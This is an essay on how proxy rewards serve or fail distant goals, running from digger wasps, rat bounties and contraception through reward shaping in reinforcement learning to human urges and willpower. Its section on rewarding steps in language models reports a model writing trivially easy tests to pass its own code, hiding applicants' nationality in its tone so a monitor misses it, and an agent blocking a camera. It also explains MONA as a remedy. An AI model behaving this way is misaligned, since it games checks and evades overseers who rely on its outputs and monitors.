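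Fabre himself had found that wasps in a second colony of the same species behaved differently, dragging the cricket straight in after a few attempts. Keijzer then follows the test through later work by George and Elizabeth Peckham, Gerard Baerends, Walter Teschner and Jane Brockmann, some of it on wasps that hunt grasshoppers or caterpillars.

| Observer | Wasps | How long the repetition lasted |
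|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | First colony | Up to forty times, without a change |
| Fabre, 1879 | Second colony | Usually a few times |
| The Peckhams, around 1900 | One wasp, on three days | Four to seven times |
| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to twenty times |
| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | Three or four times at most |
| Brockmann, 1985 | 31 great golden digger wasps | Twelve repeated the visit all fifteen times |

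Brockmann's study is the most systematic. She put the prey in fifteen different places around the entrance, in random order. Ten of her wasps broke the pattern and pulled the prey in, five gave up looking for it, and four didn't finish for other reasons. When she retested fourteen wasps, four got stuck in the pattern and five broke it.

Keijzer concludes that endless repetition is not typical, and the table supports this. But his emphasis on flexibility needs some qualification, because more than a third of Brockmann's wasps went through the whole series without changing their behaviour. The old story of endless repetition therefore exaggerates a real tendency.

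The visit may also be more useful than it looks. Some wasps use it to turn round, so they can come up head first and seize the prey. Wasps might also visit to check for parasites. Brockmann thought the repetition was almost certainly adaptive, because prey can easily get stuck if a wasp pulls it in backwards without first repositioning it and re-entering the nest. If no experimenter keeps moving the cricket, and a stuck cricket is 100 times as bad for the wasp as a visit, the wasp should make the visit whenever skipping it would raise the chance of getting stuck by more than one percentage point.

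Prey sometimes moves without an experimenter moving it. Some wasps nest on sandy slopes, where caterpillars slide away from the entrance. Teschner watched one wasp lose her caterpillar this way six times. On the seventh attempt, the wasp gripped it by the middle instead of the front, held it above the entrance with her legs while she turned, and got it in.

Digger wasps can also respond to the state of their young. Baerends found that *Ammophila adriaansei* looks after several nests at once and inspects each one before bringing more food. When he changed the number of caterpillars in artificial nests, a single inspection affected how much food the wasp brought for the rest of that day and even the next. So a wasp may fail to register that she has just checked the burrow, yet remember how much food several larvae need.

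*The Road to Wanting*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, suggests that a wasp that breaks the pattern behaves as though she can learn from a failed policy, but that she might only be following a further rule about when to skip a step. Either would be enough to get the cricket into the burrow. The stuck wasps do not respond to having done the same thing many times without getting further.

### When the reward itself makes a proxy worse

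A proxy can also fail because rewarding it encourages people to find ways of producing it that don't serve the goal. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, call this *proxy failure*. They argue that in brains, economies and ecosystems alike, selecting or rewarding by an imperfect measure of a goal creates a pressure that tends to make the measure less accurate.

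The dead rats of the title come from a city that paid rat catchers for each tail they delivered, a story told in an interview about the article (University of Bonn, 2023). Tails had been a reasonable measure of dead rats, but the payments made them unreliable. Rats without tails soon appeared in the streets, presumably because catchers had let them go to breed, and some people set up rat farms.

Suppose a teacher has ten hours. An hour of ordinary teaching adds one unit of learning and one point to a test score, while an hour of practice on test questions adds two points and no learning. A teacher who cares only about learning will produce ten units of it and a score of 10. One who cares only about the score will produce a score of 20 and no learning, so the score no longer measures learning.

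Usually the failure is only partial. If only the first three hours of test practice help, the second teacher will spend three hours on practice and seven on teaching, for a score of 13. The pupils still gain seven units of learning. John and colleagues stress that proxy failure is often partial, and much of their work concerns what limits it. In this example, the limit is how far anyone can raise the score without teaching.

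Their theory fits some of the animal cases better than others. Breeders who selected bees for the size of their pollen stores got more pollen but, for a time, less brood, which is a clear case of selection acting on a proxy. Beer bottles fit the theory less well, because their makers gained nothing by attracting beetles and the bottles matched a female's colour by accident. A trap that people improve until pests prefer it fits much better, since people are strengthening the cue without providing the result. Selection on animals can also weaken their response to a false cue, because beetles that ignored bottles would leave more young.

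An accidental mismatch between an immediate reward and the goal it served may stay the same size for years. But if someone profits from producing the cue, or the animal is good at finding new ways to get the reward, the mismatch will tend to grow and become more dangerous.

### Rewards that compete over time

John and colleagues describe addiction as a failure in which a misleading reward signal draws someone away from fitness, usefulness or wellbeing. The psychiatrist George Ainslie objects that this doesn't tell us how to recognise a misleading signal. In *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards* (Ainslie, 2024), he points out that addictive and useful choices depend on the same process in the brain. He argues that we can tell them apart only by how preferences change over time.

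On his account, a reward has hijacked someone's behaviour when they prefer it only temporarily, and a goal is something they still want once that preference has passed. He attributes some temporary preferences to the hyperbolic discounting that made pigeons switch between a small, early reward and a larger, later one. He attributes others to a sudden burst of appetite, caused by a drug or strong emotion, that people don't fully anticipate.

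Suppose an evening of drinking is worth 3 to someone, and a clear head eight hours later is worth 10. If *k* is 1 per hour, then when the drinks are available they are worth 3, and the clear head is worth only 10/9, or about 1.1. A day earlier the values are 0.12 and 0.30, so the clear head is worth more. The preference changes about two and a half hours before the first drink. For most of the week this person wants to stay sober, and by Ainslie's test the drinking is a hijack.

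This test can be applied without knowing what natural selection favoured. It can also distinguish a person who enjoys wine from one who keeps regretting it. But a harmful habit would pass the test if the person wanted it steadily, and Ainslie accepts that only an eventual loss of fitness could distinguish such a habit from a normal goal. The test is also of little use for the beetle, whose preference for the bottle never changed.

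Ainslie thinks fitness is the wrong standard for people. Selection works too slowly to keep rewards up to date. It seems to be reducing the attraction of alcohol in some populations, through a gene that makes drinking less pleasant, but any such correction takes generations. People judge their welfare by patterns of reward, whose connection with fitness is only historical. Welfare and fitness can even conflict, he writes, as when birth control makes people better off but leaves them with fewer children.

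### Contraception and falling birth rates

Sexual desire used to lead to children whether or not people wanted them. Reliable contraception lets people satisfy the desire and decide separately whether to have children. Birth rates have also fallen. Women worldwide now have a little over two children on average, less than half as many as in the early 1960s, and well under two in many rich countries.

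Contraception lets people have fewer children but doesn't explain why they want fewer, so it can't be the whole explanation. Rayo and Robson point to the *demographic transition*, when incomes rose and fertility fell. If people wanted offspring above all, we might expect them to spend extra income on having more. They take the fall in fertility as strong initial evidence that people readily give up expected offspring for other things they value.

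According to *Evolution of the polycrisis*, biologists use the term "evolutionary trap" almost entirely for other species and speak of "mismatch" in humans, although both terms refer to old responses in new conditions. There is also substantive disagreement about the human case.

Yudkowsky argues that the proxy failed once people could reason their way around it. His evidence is that contraception exists and is widely used, and that people who could afford more children choose not to have them. On this view, greater intelligence made the failure worse, because inventing the pill required the ability to plan well.

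Jacob Cannell argued the opposite in 2023, that the size of the human population shows the proxy worked. There were perhaps a few million people when farming began, and there are now more than eight billion. Chimpanzees, whose ancestors had much the same drives and far less ability to reason, number in the hundreds of thousands. If reasoning had turned people against reproduction, the best reasoners among the apes would probably not have become by far the most numerous.

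Reasoning helped people grow more food, keep warm and cure their children's diseases, but it also helped them avoid pregnancy. The size of the human population reflects all these effects together. It is good evidence that hunger, fear and love of children kept serving reproduction as people became cleverer, but weaker evidence about sexual desire, whose link to reproduction has partly broken. Many people who use contraception have children later because they want them, so the desire for children now leads to some of the births that sexual desire used to cause.

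Whether behaviour seems to serve its goal also depends on the period considered. If women averaged 1.5 children from now on, when about 2.1 are needed to replace the parents, each generation would be about 71% as large as the one before. After ten generations, or roughly three centuries, eight billion people would have become about 280 million, roughly the population of two thousand years ago. For most of that time, humans would still be numerous enough to seem very successful, even though every generation had failed to replace itself.

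| What one measures | Period | Reading it supports |
|---|---|---|
| People alive | Since farming began | The rewards worked |
| Children per woman, against the number that replaces the parents | Recent decades, in many countries | The rewards are failing |
| How well people's lives go, by their own lights | Since contraception became common | Contraception is a benefit |

Natural selection depends on how many descendants one kind of individual leaves compared with others in the same population, which is not quite the same as any of these. A couple with two surviving children falls behind if other couples average three, and gets ahead if the others average 1.5. Whether a population is growing or shrinking therefore doesn't show how well each of its members is doing by this measure. Nor does the number of children settle the matter, because parents with small families might end up with more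 grandchildren if they could give each child a much better start. A low birth rate alone therefore can't prove that people are losing fitness.

Contraception changes which desires lead people to leave more descendants. When sex usually led to children, people with strong sexual desire could leave many descendants whether or not they wanted children. Now a wish for children matters more. *The evolution of personality disorders* suggests that contraceptives and changes in the law have already hampered people whose reproductive success depended on uncommitted sex. If the wish for children is partly inherited, selection should strengthen it, and later generations may have a desire more closely tied to having children. But this would take many generations, and circumstances could change again before it had gone far.

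## Can an immediate reward be added without changing which behaviour is best?

Natural selection may take many generations to correct a reward that no longer serves its old goal. Someone who trains a computer program chooses its rewards, and so can ask in advance whether an extra reward will change which behaviour is best. Researchers in *reinforcement learning*, the study of programs that learn from reward, can state this question exactly and, for one kind of extra reward, answer it exactly.

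*Reward shaping*, which means adding intermediate rewards to help a learner reach a distant goal, can go wrong. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the program for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away. According to a passage quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned rewards on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

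Klassen reduces the problem to four positions in a row, with the goal just beyond the fourth. Each move along the row costs 1, and the move from the fourth position to the goal brings 100. If each forward move along the row also earns a bonus of 3, it brings a net 2, while a backward move costs 1, so the bicycle gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. If it doesn't discount later rewards, it can repeat this any number of times and still collect the 100 afterwards. Raising the reward at the goal to 1,000 wouldn't help, because the extra trips don't forfeit it.

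Discounting future rewards steeply enough can stop the bonus from changing which behaviour is best. If a reward loses 1% of its value for each move of waiting, riding straight to the goal is worth about 103 from the first position, and going back and forth for ever is worth about 51. If a reward loses only 0.1% per move, riding straight to the goal is worth about 106 and going back and forth about 501, so the bonus misleads a more patient learner.

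### Payments that cancel

The remedy is to penalise the bicycle for lost progress. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that one way of doing this never changes which behaviour is best. They describe a task as a set of *states*, the situations a learner can be in. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an act in each state. The best policy brings the largest total reward on average, after each reward *t* moves away is multiplied by γ^*t*, where γ plays the same role as δ in the exponential discount curve.

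The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its *potential*, which might represent how close the state is to the goal. For a move from *s* to *s′*, the learner gets its ordinary reward plus

γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*).

The theorem states that any policy that is best with these extra rewards is also best without them, and vice versa.

Suppose the four positions in the row have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). The table shows the bicycle moving from the first position to the third and back.

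| Move | No extra reward | Bonus for moving forward | Change in potential added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| 2 to 3 | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| 3 to 2 | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| 2 to 1 | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Whole loop | −4 | +2 | −4 |

The bonus changes the loop's total reward from −4 to +2. With potentials, the bicycle also loses 3 for each position it moves back, so the total returns to −4.

The same cancellation happens on any route. The potential of each state along the way counts once as a gain, when the learner arrives, and once as a loss, when it leaves. With discounting, all the extra payments over an endless future add up to −Φ(*s*), where *s* is the starting state. If *V*(*s*) is the value of some policy from that state, its value with the extra rewards is therefore

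*V′*(*s*) = *V*(*s*) − Φ(*s*).

The same amount is subtracted from every policy's total reward, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Klassen points out that nearly best policies therefore also remain nearly best.

The γ in the formula also matters, because without it the learner could gain reward by moving back and forth. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the learner moves from a state with a potential of 0 to one with a potential of 3, then back. If it got 3 for going and lost 3 for returning, the later loss would be discounted to 2.97, and the learner would gain 0.03 on each round trip. With the formula, it gets 2.97 for going and loses 3 for returning, which is also discounted to 2.97, so the round trip gains nothing.

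The theorem has several conditions:

- The task has a finite number of states, and the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and act.
- The potential depends only on the state, and the formula uses the learner's own γ.
- If γ is 1, every policy must eventually reach an end state that brings no further reward. In the row of positions, the bicycle would have to slip towards the goal now and then, since otherwise it could go back and forth for ever.

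Ng and colleagues also showed that, unless the designer knows more about the task, any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy earn the most reward. Some such rewards are harmless. In the undiscounted row, a forward bonus of 1 would do no harm, because going forward and back would still give a net reward of −1, but the designer has to know the penalties to be sure of this. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler bonuses that lack the guarantee.

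The guarantee also covers only which behaviour is best under the original reward. If a designer rewards a program for passing a test when the goal is for it to learn the subject, the added rewards will not correct that mistake.

### A first guess about the future

A learner may never find the best policy. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains how shaping affects the search by comparing two learners that estimate the value of each act in each state. One gets the extra rewards, while the other gets none but starts with its estimates raised by the potential of each state. He proved that the same experiences change both sets of estimates by the same amounts. If the learners choose by comparing the estimates for different acts, as most do, they also choose in the same way.

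Shaping of this kind therefore works like an initial estimate of how good each state is, which speeds up learning if it is good but can slow it badly if it is not. In a task that rewards only reaching a goal, the time a learner needs to first reach the goal may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if its initial estimates are too low. The time grows much more slowly if the estimates are high enough and each action always has the same result.

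The best possible guess is the true value of each state under the best policy. In Klassen's row, without discounting, these values are 97, 98, 99 and 100, and the goal itself has a value of 0 because nothing follows it. With these as potentials, each correct move brings a total reward of exactly 0:

- Moving from the second position to the third brings −1 + 99 − 98 = 0.
- Moving from the second position back to the first brings −1 + 97 − 98 = −2.

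A learner that looked only at its next reward would ride straight to the goal. Immediate rewards can therefore completely replace the learner's foresight in this example, but only because the designer has already worked out the future consequences and built them into the rewards.

A designer usually has to estimate the potential. In one experiment Klassen describes, a learner on a grid had to collect four flags in order and then reach a goal. The potential was roughly minus the number of moves still needed, assuming that the flags divided the journey into five equal parts. If the whole journey takes about 20 moves, each flag raises the potential by 4. The learner gets a reward for each stage of the task, as an animal might, and nobody has to work out the best route between the flags.

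### When a different reward works better

Shaping does not change which policy is best, but some learners could never follow that policy, however long they practised. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, therefore proposed choosing the reward by its results. They separate the reward that guides the learner from the designer's goal, which is a score *F*, called fitness, for the learner's whole life. The *optimal reward* is the reward function that gives this particular learner the highest average *F* across the range of environments it might meet. It can reward things that don't count towards *F*.

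In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues tested this with a simulated bird that looks for worms in a grid of three dead-end corridors. There is one worm at a time, at the end of a corridor, and the bird can't see it from anywhere else. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird's fitness is the number of worms it eats in 10,000 moves.

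The bird learns a model of the grid and always chooses the action that looks best under that model. But the model includes only where the bird is, whether it is hungry and whether there is a worm beside it, so the bird doesn't remember which corridors it has just found empty. Singh and colleagues compared rewards with two parts, one for eating and one for taking an action the bird hadn't recently taken in that place. If it last took the same action there *c* moves ago, the second part is its weight times (1 − 1/*c*), so an action repeated after ten moves earns 0.9 of the full amount.

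| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on acts not done recently | Worms eaten on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Nothing, so the bird acts at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best combination found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

When eating was its only reward, the bird did far worse than one that moved at random. Its model led it to expect worms where it had found them before, and it usually got stuck. The best reward made it keep searching the corridors, and it ate over 370 times as many worms. It still needed some reward for eating, because otherwise it would have had no reason to eat the worms it found.

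Potential-based shaping couldn't have produced this improvement, because it would have preserved the policy that looked best under the bird's faulty model, which was the policy that got it stuck. The bird needed a reward that changed which behaviour looked best and kept doing so for life.

An experiment in the 2009 paper shows that such a reward also has to be the right size. The learner's fitness increased only when it ate, but it couldn't eat while thirsty, and food and water were in different places. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions. All those that did better than the best reward based only on eating also penalised thirst. The best penalty for being thirsty while hungry was 0.04, and only a fairly narrow range around it worked well. With other rewards the learner spent far less time thirsty but did not eat often enough, much like the bees that hoarded pollen at the expense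 of their brood.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue more generally, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, that well-designed internal rewards can help a limited learner serve its designer's goals. Samuelson and Swinkels reach a similar result for evolved tastes, which help an animal only if it misreads its situation.

These results come from very small simulated worlds, and they depend on the researchers being able to score an agent's whole life. The researchers could try thousands of rewards because a failed life used only some computing time and because they could count the worms eaten unambiguously. A designer who can't measure the real goal this well risks proxy failure, and even a well-chosen reward may not suit environments that the designer didn't test.

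### Rewarding steps in language models

A language model can take several steps of reasoning or action before it reaches a result, and developers can reward only the final answer or judge each step as well. Judging steps gives more detailed feedback and can discourage a bad method that happens to reach a good answer. Rewarding only the answer lets the model find methods that nobody would have thought to approve, including ways of cheating.

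Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) found in *MONA* that rewards for individual steps don't prevent cheating if the model still learns to maximise their total. In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program to pass them. Another language model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score depended on how many of the tests it passed.

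With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, such as a set in which every test had the same answer. It then wrote programs that passed these tests without solving the problem. Its rewards rose, but it did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. Easy tests are useful to the model only because it writes the program next, and a poor program needs easy tests to pass.

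Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step *reward hacking*, which means getting a high reward through a series of acts that the designer wouldn't want. Their remedy, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), makes the learner short-sighted and leaves the foresight to an overseer. An ordinary learner chooses an act to maximise its present reward plus its discounted future rewards. A MONA learner maximises only

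*r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ,

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward for the present step and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's judgement of how much the step will help later. The overseer can be a person, another model or a fixed formula. This resembles the bicycle with perfect potentials, which needed to look only one move ahead. But in MONA the designer gives up the theorem's guarantee on purpose, because the policy that is best for the original reward may be a way of cheating.

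In the programming experiment, both methods used the same rewards for each step. The MONA model earned less reward in training but did better on the tests it hadn't seen. It also tried writing easy tests, but the reward for the program never reinforced this.

In a second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

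The ordinarily trained model scored higher than is possible without using nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The model had learned to encode nationality in its tone. For example, it described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English applicant with more doubt. When the researchers changed only the nationalities in the applications, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model's performance didn't change, and was about as good as possible without using nationality.

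The monitor may have had little effect. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, and the ordinary model still hid it. They think the model probably tended to avoid mentioning nationality even before this training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training for a final result can produce hidden signals, but weaker evidence that the monitor caused the hiding.

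Both of these tasks had only two steps. To study longer ones, Farquhar and colleagues used a simple grid in which a learner earned 1 for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 per move. The task ended once a camera detected a box going in. By blocking the camera with one box, the learner could push both boxes in and collect a second reward, which would offset up to 100 extra moves. A learner that looked one step ahead, with perfect approval, pushed in one box as intended, but one that looked far enough ahead learned to block the camera. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the learner had to look further ahead to do the task well, but there was still a range of planning distances at which it succeeded without blocking the camera.

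The overseer must base approval on a prediction of what will help, not on a measurement of what happened. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the loan model made after reading the rewritten application. The model again learned to hide nationality in its tone, because doing so led the copy to better-scoring decisions. More accurate predictions could cause the same problem. If the overseer let traders bet on each application's final score, the traders might notice the hidden signal and bet on a high score, and the overseer would then approve the rewrite that contained it.

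MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. It could also earn reward by misleading the overseer about the current step. Smaller steps are easier to judge, but the overseer then has to predict each one's value further ahead.

The main drawback is that the learner won't learn a good strategy if the overseer can't see why it is good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that expert players first took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They advised better monitoring first, and intended MONA for later systems whose plans people can no longer reliably check.

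## Can people live by urges alone?

A learner trained with MONA does not need to look beyond its next reward because an overseer judges which steps will help later. Parents do much the same when they praise small children for brushing their teeth. Most adults have no overseer, so if they did only what felt attractive at the time, nobody would make the dull but necessary steps attractive.

Anna Salamon, who writes about rationality, argues that nobody could live well by urges alone. She distinguishes two kinds of wanting. *Urges* are emotional pulls towards something concrete, such as the cup of hot cocoa in front of us. *Goals* are what we tell ourselves we are aiming at when we think and plan, such as exercising three times a week. A goal in this sense is always something a person has in mind, unlike the distant goals a bee can serve without knowing it.

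### The oil change

When Salamon gets into her car, she has a definite urge for it to work. But without planning, she writes, there would never be a moment when what she most wanted was to take it for an oil change. Urges can get us to the fridge or make us sprint for first base, but they won't get us through the separate tasks that a long project needs. She thinks we will probably need goals to find and keep a job, live somewhere reasonably clean, or learn a skill that isn't rewarding at first.

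Raising the value of the result wouldn't help. Suppose skipping oil changes will eventually ruin a $5,000 engine. A driver who never thinks about the engine feels no more drawn to the garage than if the engine were worth $500, because the car runs just as it did last week. The driver always finds something else more attractive than going to the garage, even if only slightly.

Some chores produce urges. One of Salamon's readers claimed to live more or less by urges, cleaning when dirt on the floor annoyed their bare feet and doing laundry when the hamper was full. This works when neglect becomes unpleasant before it does serious harm. A dashboard warning light can prompt a driver in the same way, but only because an engineer foresaw the need for it. The reader also admitted that their parents gave them reasons to do things they would otherwise have had no urge to do.

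Another reader, who had abandoned too many plans to trust them, doubted that people need specific goals. This reader thought instead about resources such as money, which would help with whatever they wanted later. Saving still takes foresight, since it means giving something up now, but it requires knowing much less about the future than a detailed plan does.

### Goals without urges

Goals don't work well by themselves either. Salamon describes a student named Joe, who studies for long hours and is proud of how driven he is. During those hours he often looks out the window, doodles, or runs his eyes over the text while thinking of something else.

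Having a goal can even take the place of pursuing it. Putting "write thank-you notes for wedding gifts" on her to-do list made Salamon feel that she had dealt with the matter. She also imagines a woman called Sheila who insists that she wants a job but barely looks for one. Sheila owes her friends money and needs to borrow more, so saying she wants a job helps her whether or not she looks for one.

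Salamon thinks people usually do care about the goals they profess, even when they pursue them badly. People are as bad at researching hospitals for themselves as for their parents, but that doesn't mean they are indifferent to staying alive. They would run from a tiger, and might fight one to protect their parents. In her view, the goal of survival is much more closely connected to an urge when facing a tiger than when choosing a hospital. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because it is also obvious what to do about a tiger. Choosing a hospital is hard, and people might do it badly even with a strong urge to do it well.

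### Approval for each step

If urges don't prompt the necessary steps and goals often fail to motivate us, how do people finish long projects? Salamon argues that other people's approval immediately rewards many of the steps. She thinks people get into the habit of wearing seat belts partly because their parents and friends approve. They wash so that others won't notice a smell, and clean the house before visitors come. Approval also helps them keep to plans for exercise, study and retirement saving.

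She argues that people are much worse at taking precautions that bring no approval. For example, she believes that driving a light-coloured car lowers the risk of dying in a crash by something like 20%, but many people buy dark cars, and their friends don't think them reckless for it. She gives no source for the figure, so the example illustrates her claim better than it supports it.

People are no better at planning for status than for health, so she doesn't conclude that they care only about status. Most people who are unhappily single, for instance, don't systematically practise their social skills unless those around them encourage it. One reader questioned whether poor social skills are usually what keeps people single, since if they aren't, not practising them isn't a failure to plan.

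Approval, like any proxy, can also reward the wrong thing, because it depends on what other people can see. Joe's family can see that he spends the evening at his desk, but not whether he is thinking about his textbook. If they praise him for the hours he spends there, he may learn to sit at his desk without studying.

### Do goals recruit their own urges?

One critic thought Salamon had exaggerated the gap between goals and urges. People do make long-term plans for status, such as going to law school or medical school, and for health, such as watching their weight or having regular check-ups. Few do exercises to attach urges to their goals. The critic argued that if goals had so little power of their own, most people would be living as badly as the friends Salamon describes, who tried to give up goals and live by desire.

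On this view, strong goals bring urges with them. Someone who badly wants to be a doctor will start to find anatomy interesting, or at least feel uneasy when they neglect it. The critic attributed most failures to limited willpower, arguing that making decisions tires people, so they save their effort for the goals that matter most and give up the others.

Medical school is weak evidence that people can pursue distant goals without immediate rewards, because it comes with frequent exams, grades, classmates and proud relatives. A student who gets through it may have been following a series of immediate rewards that the school arranged. Someone who worked alone for years on something nobody else knew about would be better evidence.

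The two explanations also predict different failures. If willpower is the problem, people should mostly neglect their less important goals, and do so when tired. If the problem is a missing link to an urge, they should neglect even very important goals when well rested, if nothing about the next step attracts them. Choosing a hospital is important and most people rarely have to do it, so failures there fit Salamon's explanation better. Neither she nor her critic had measurements, however, and each explanation could be true of some people.

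### The thought of going to the gym

A deeper objection to setting urges against goals is that thinking about a distant goal can be rewarding now. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about the brain, develops this idea in *Intro to brain like AGI safety 6 big picture of motivation*.

In his model, the cortex produces a thought, which may be a plan, a memory or an idea of what to do next. Other circuits, trained by experience, predict what the thought will lead to, such as a sweet taste or pain. Circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which he thinks are mostly inborn, use these predictions and the body's current state to judge whether the thought is good or bad overall, a judgement he calls *valence*. If the valence is positive, the thought lasts and can start to control what the person does. If it is very negative, the person drops the thought and another takes its place.

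When a reader wondered whether the craving for chocolate and the resolve to abstain came from two independent systems of value, Byrnes replied with the example of the gym. He thinks a single system judges both. "I'm going to the gym so that I can get muscular" is one thought that already includes the reward, so we don't have to imagine someone accepting an unrewarding trip for the sake of a reward months later. Suppose the thought of exercising has a value of −3 and the thought of being muscular has a value of 5. The combined thought has a value of 2, so the person goes. If they stop thinking about being muscular on the way, only the −3 remains, and they may turn back.

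This differs from chaining, in which a stimulus gains value only after the animal has met it on the way to a reward. A person can feel attracted to a result they have never reached, and to a route they have only just thought of. According to Byrnes, a plan to visit a sweet shop may seem good because it brings to mind eating sweets, an idea that has occurred together with pleasure before. Being muscular might seem good because it would impress people whose opinion matters. William James's claim that only another impulse can hold back an impulse fits this model well.

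In the model, people also consider plans one at a time. Someone thinks of going to the gym, then of going to a café instead, and if the café seems worse, the gym comes back to mind. Byrnes cites a 2007 study by Johnson and Redish in which recordings from the hippocampus indicated that rats at a fork in a maze imagined each route in turn. So a good plan has no effect until somebody thinks of it. A driver might feel willing to get an oil change each time it comes to mind, but never get one because it never comes to mind while the garage is open.

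This doesn't mean that people can do without goals. If Byrnes is right, every deliberate act, including the oil change, depends on something that feels good now. But here that is the thought of a car that won't break down in January, which requires the ability to think ahead. Salamon seems to agree, since she says only that the oil change would never be attractive *without planning*. She also recommends starting a work session by choosing one thing to accomplish, then picturing it and its benefits until one has an urge for it to happen.

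Byrnes presents the model as his own belief, not a consensus among neuroscientists. The model is hard to test by watching what people do, because it can explain either outcome afterwards. If someone goes to the gym, we can say the thought of going must have been rewarding, and if they stay at home, we can say it wasn't rewarding enough. To avoid this circular reasoning, researchers would have to measure how rewarding a thought is before seeing what the person does.

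His main argument is that a mind has to start with something that feels good or bad, because otherwise we couldn't explain why a person cares about freedom and not about ironing the creases out of dollar bills. He adds that MuZero, a program that learns to play games from rewards, would act at random forever if every reward were zero, much like the simulated bird that got no reward for eating worms. This is a good reason to think that values need a starting point, but it doesn't show how far a person's later values can move away from it.

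### Willpower

When an urge conflicts with a plan, we often feel that we are on the side of the plan and that the urge comes from outside. Scott Alexander's *Willpower, Human and Machine* suggests taking this feeling fairly literally. The self that exercises willpower may be the part of the mind that makes long-term plans, and it has to compete with simpler instincts for control. Which side wins depends partly on fixed rules and partly on how often each has led to rewards in the past.

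Alexander says he doesn't know how true this is, although it fits his best guess about willpower. One complication is that a person can consciously want to binge on Doritos while trying hard not to, so the self that feels the desire may not be quite the same as the self that resists it.

He also expects artificial systems to go through a stage of weak will. A program might learn something like reflexes first and learn to plan later. Training would favour the reflexes while the program's plans were still poor, and in some situations the program might keep relying on them after its plans had improved.

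Byrnes rejects the idea of a planner fighting against drives. His example is someone on hunger strike for freedom, who may say that their hunger is an instinct and that their devotion to freedom comes from reason or their best self. He thinks both come from innate drives, and that the conflict is basically like being hungry and sleepy at the same time. The drive behind the hunger strike is social, and includes wanting the approval of people the striker admires.

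But hunger and sleepiness are equally short-sighted, whereas people seem to use their intelligence to serve the desire for freedom. A hunger striker might promise friends not to eat, or arrange never to be alone with food, but nobody takes such precautions to make sure that they give in. Byrnes explains this by a link between thinking about ourselves and imagining how we look to others. To plan how to control ourselves, we have to think about ourselves, which brings up feelings such as pride and shame, and these favour continuing the hunger strike over eating.

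If he is right, Salamon's point about approval applies more widely than she suggested. Approval can reward a step even when nobody is watching, because a person can imagine being seen. It could help someone work alone on a project for years, though it would help less with an oil change, which few people take pride in.

The two accounts of willpower are hard to tell apart by introspection, but they may have different consequences. If planning gains strength from past success, as Alexander suggests, someone whose plans have usually worked should find it easier to follow a new one, even if they don't care much about its goal. On Byrnes's account, past success should help only by making the new plan seem more promising.

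### Near and distant goals in arithmetic

A distant result may be attractive but still motivate someone too weakly to keep them working for weeks. People can deal with this by setting nearer goals that each bring some satisfaction when they reach them.

In *Cultivating Competence, Self-Efficacy, and Intrinsic Interest Through Proximal Self-Motivation*, Bandura and Schunk (1981) tested this with 40 children aged about seven to ten who were very bad at subtraction and not interested in it. A third couldn't solve a single problem on the first test. Most of the children then had up to seven half-hour sessions to work alone through 42 pages of problems.

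The experimenter suggested that one group aim to finish at least six pages in each session, and that a second group aim to finish all 42 pages by the end of the seventh session, which is the same amount of work. A third group was told only to do as many pages as possible, and a fourth took the tests without doing the lessons.

Bandura and Schunk tested the children after four sessions.

| | Near goals | Distant goal | No goal |
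|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the pages finished | 74% | 55% | 53% |
| Average time per lesson | 21 minutes | 29 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Children who later chose to do subtraction | 90% | About 40% | About 40% |

The children with near goals were also clearly better at subtraction than the others. The distant goal had no detectable effect on how much children finished or how fast they worked.

Despite these percentages, the children with a distant goal were almost on schedule. To finish 42 pages in seven sessions at a steady pace, a child would need to have done 24 after four, and they had done about 23. Those with near goals had done about 31, or nearly eight a session, though the experimenter had suggested six. Reaching a near goal evidently didn't make them stop.

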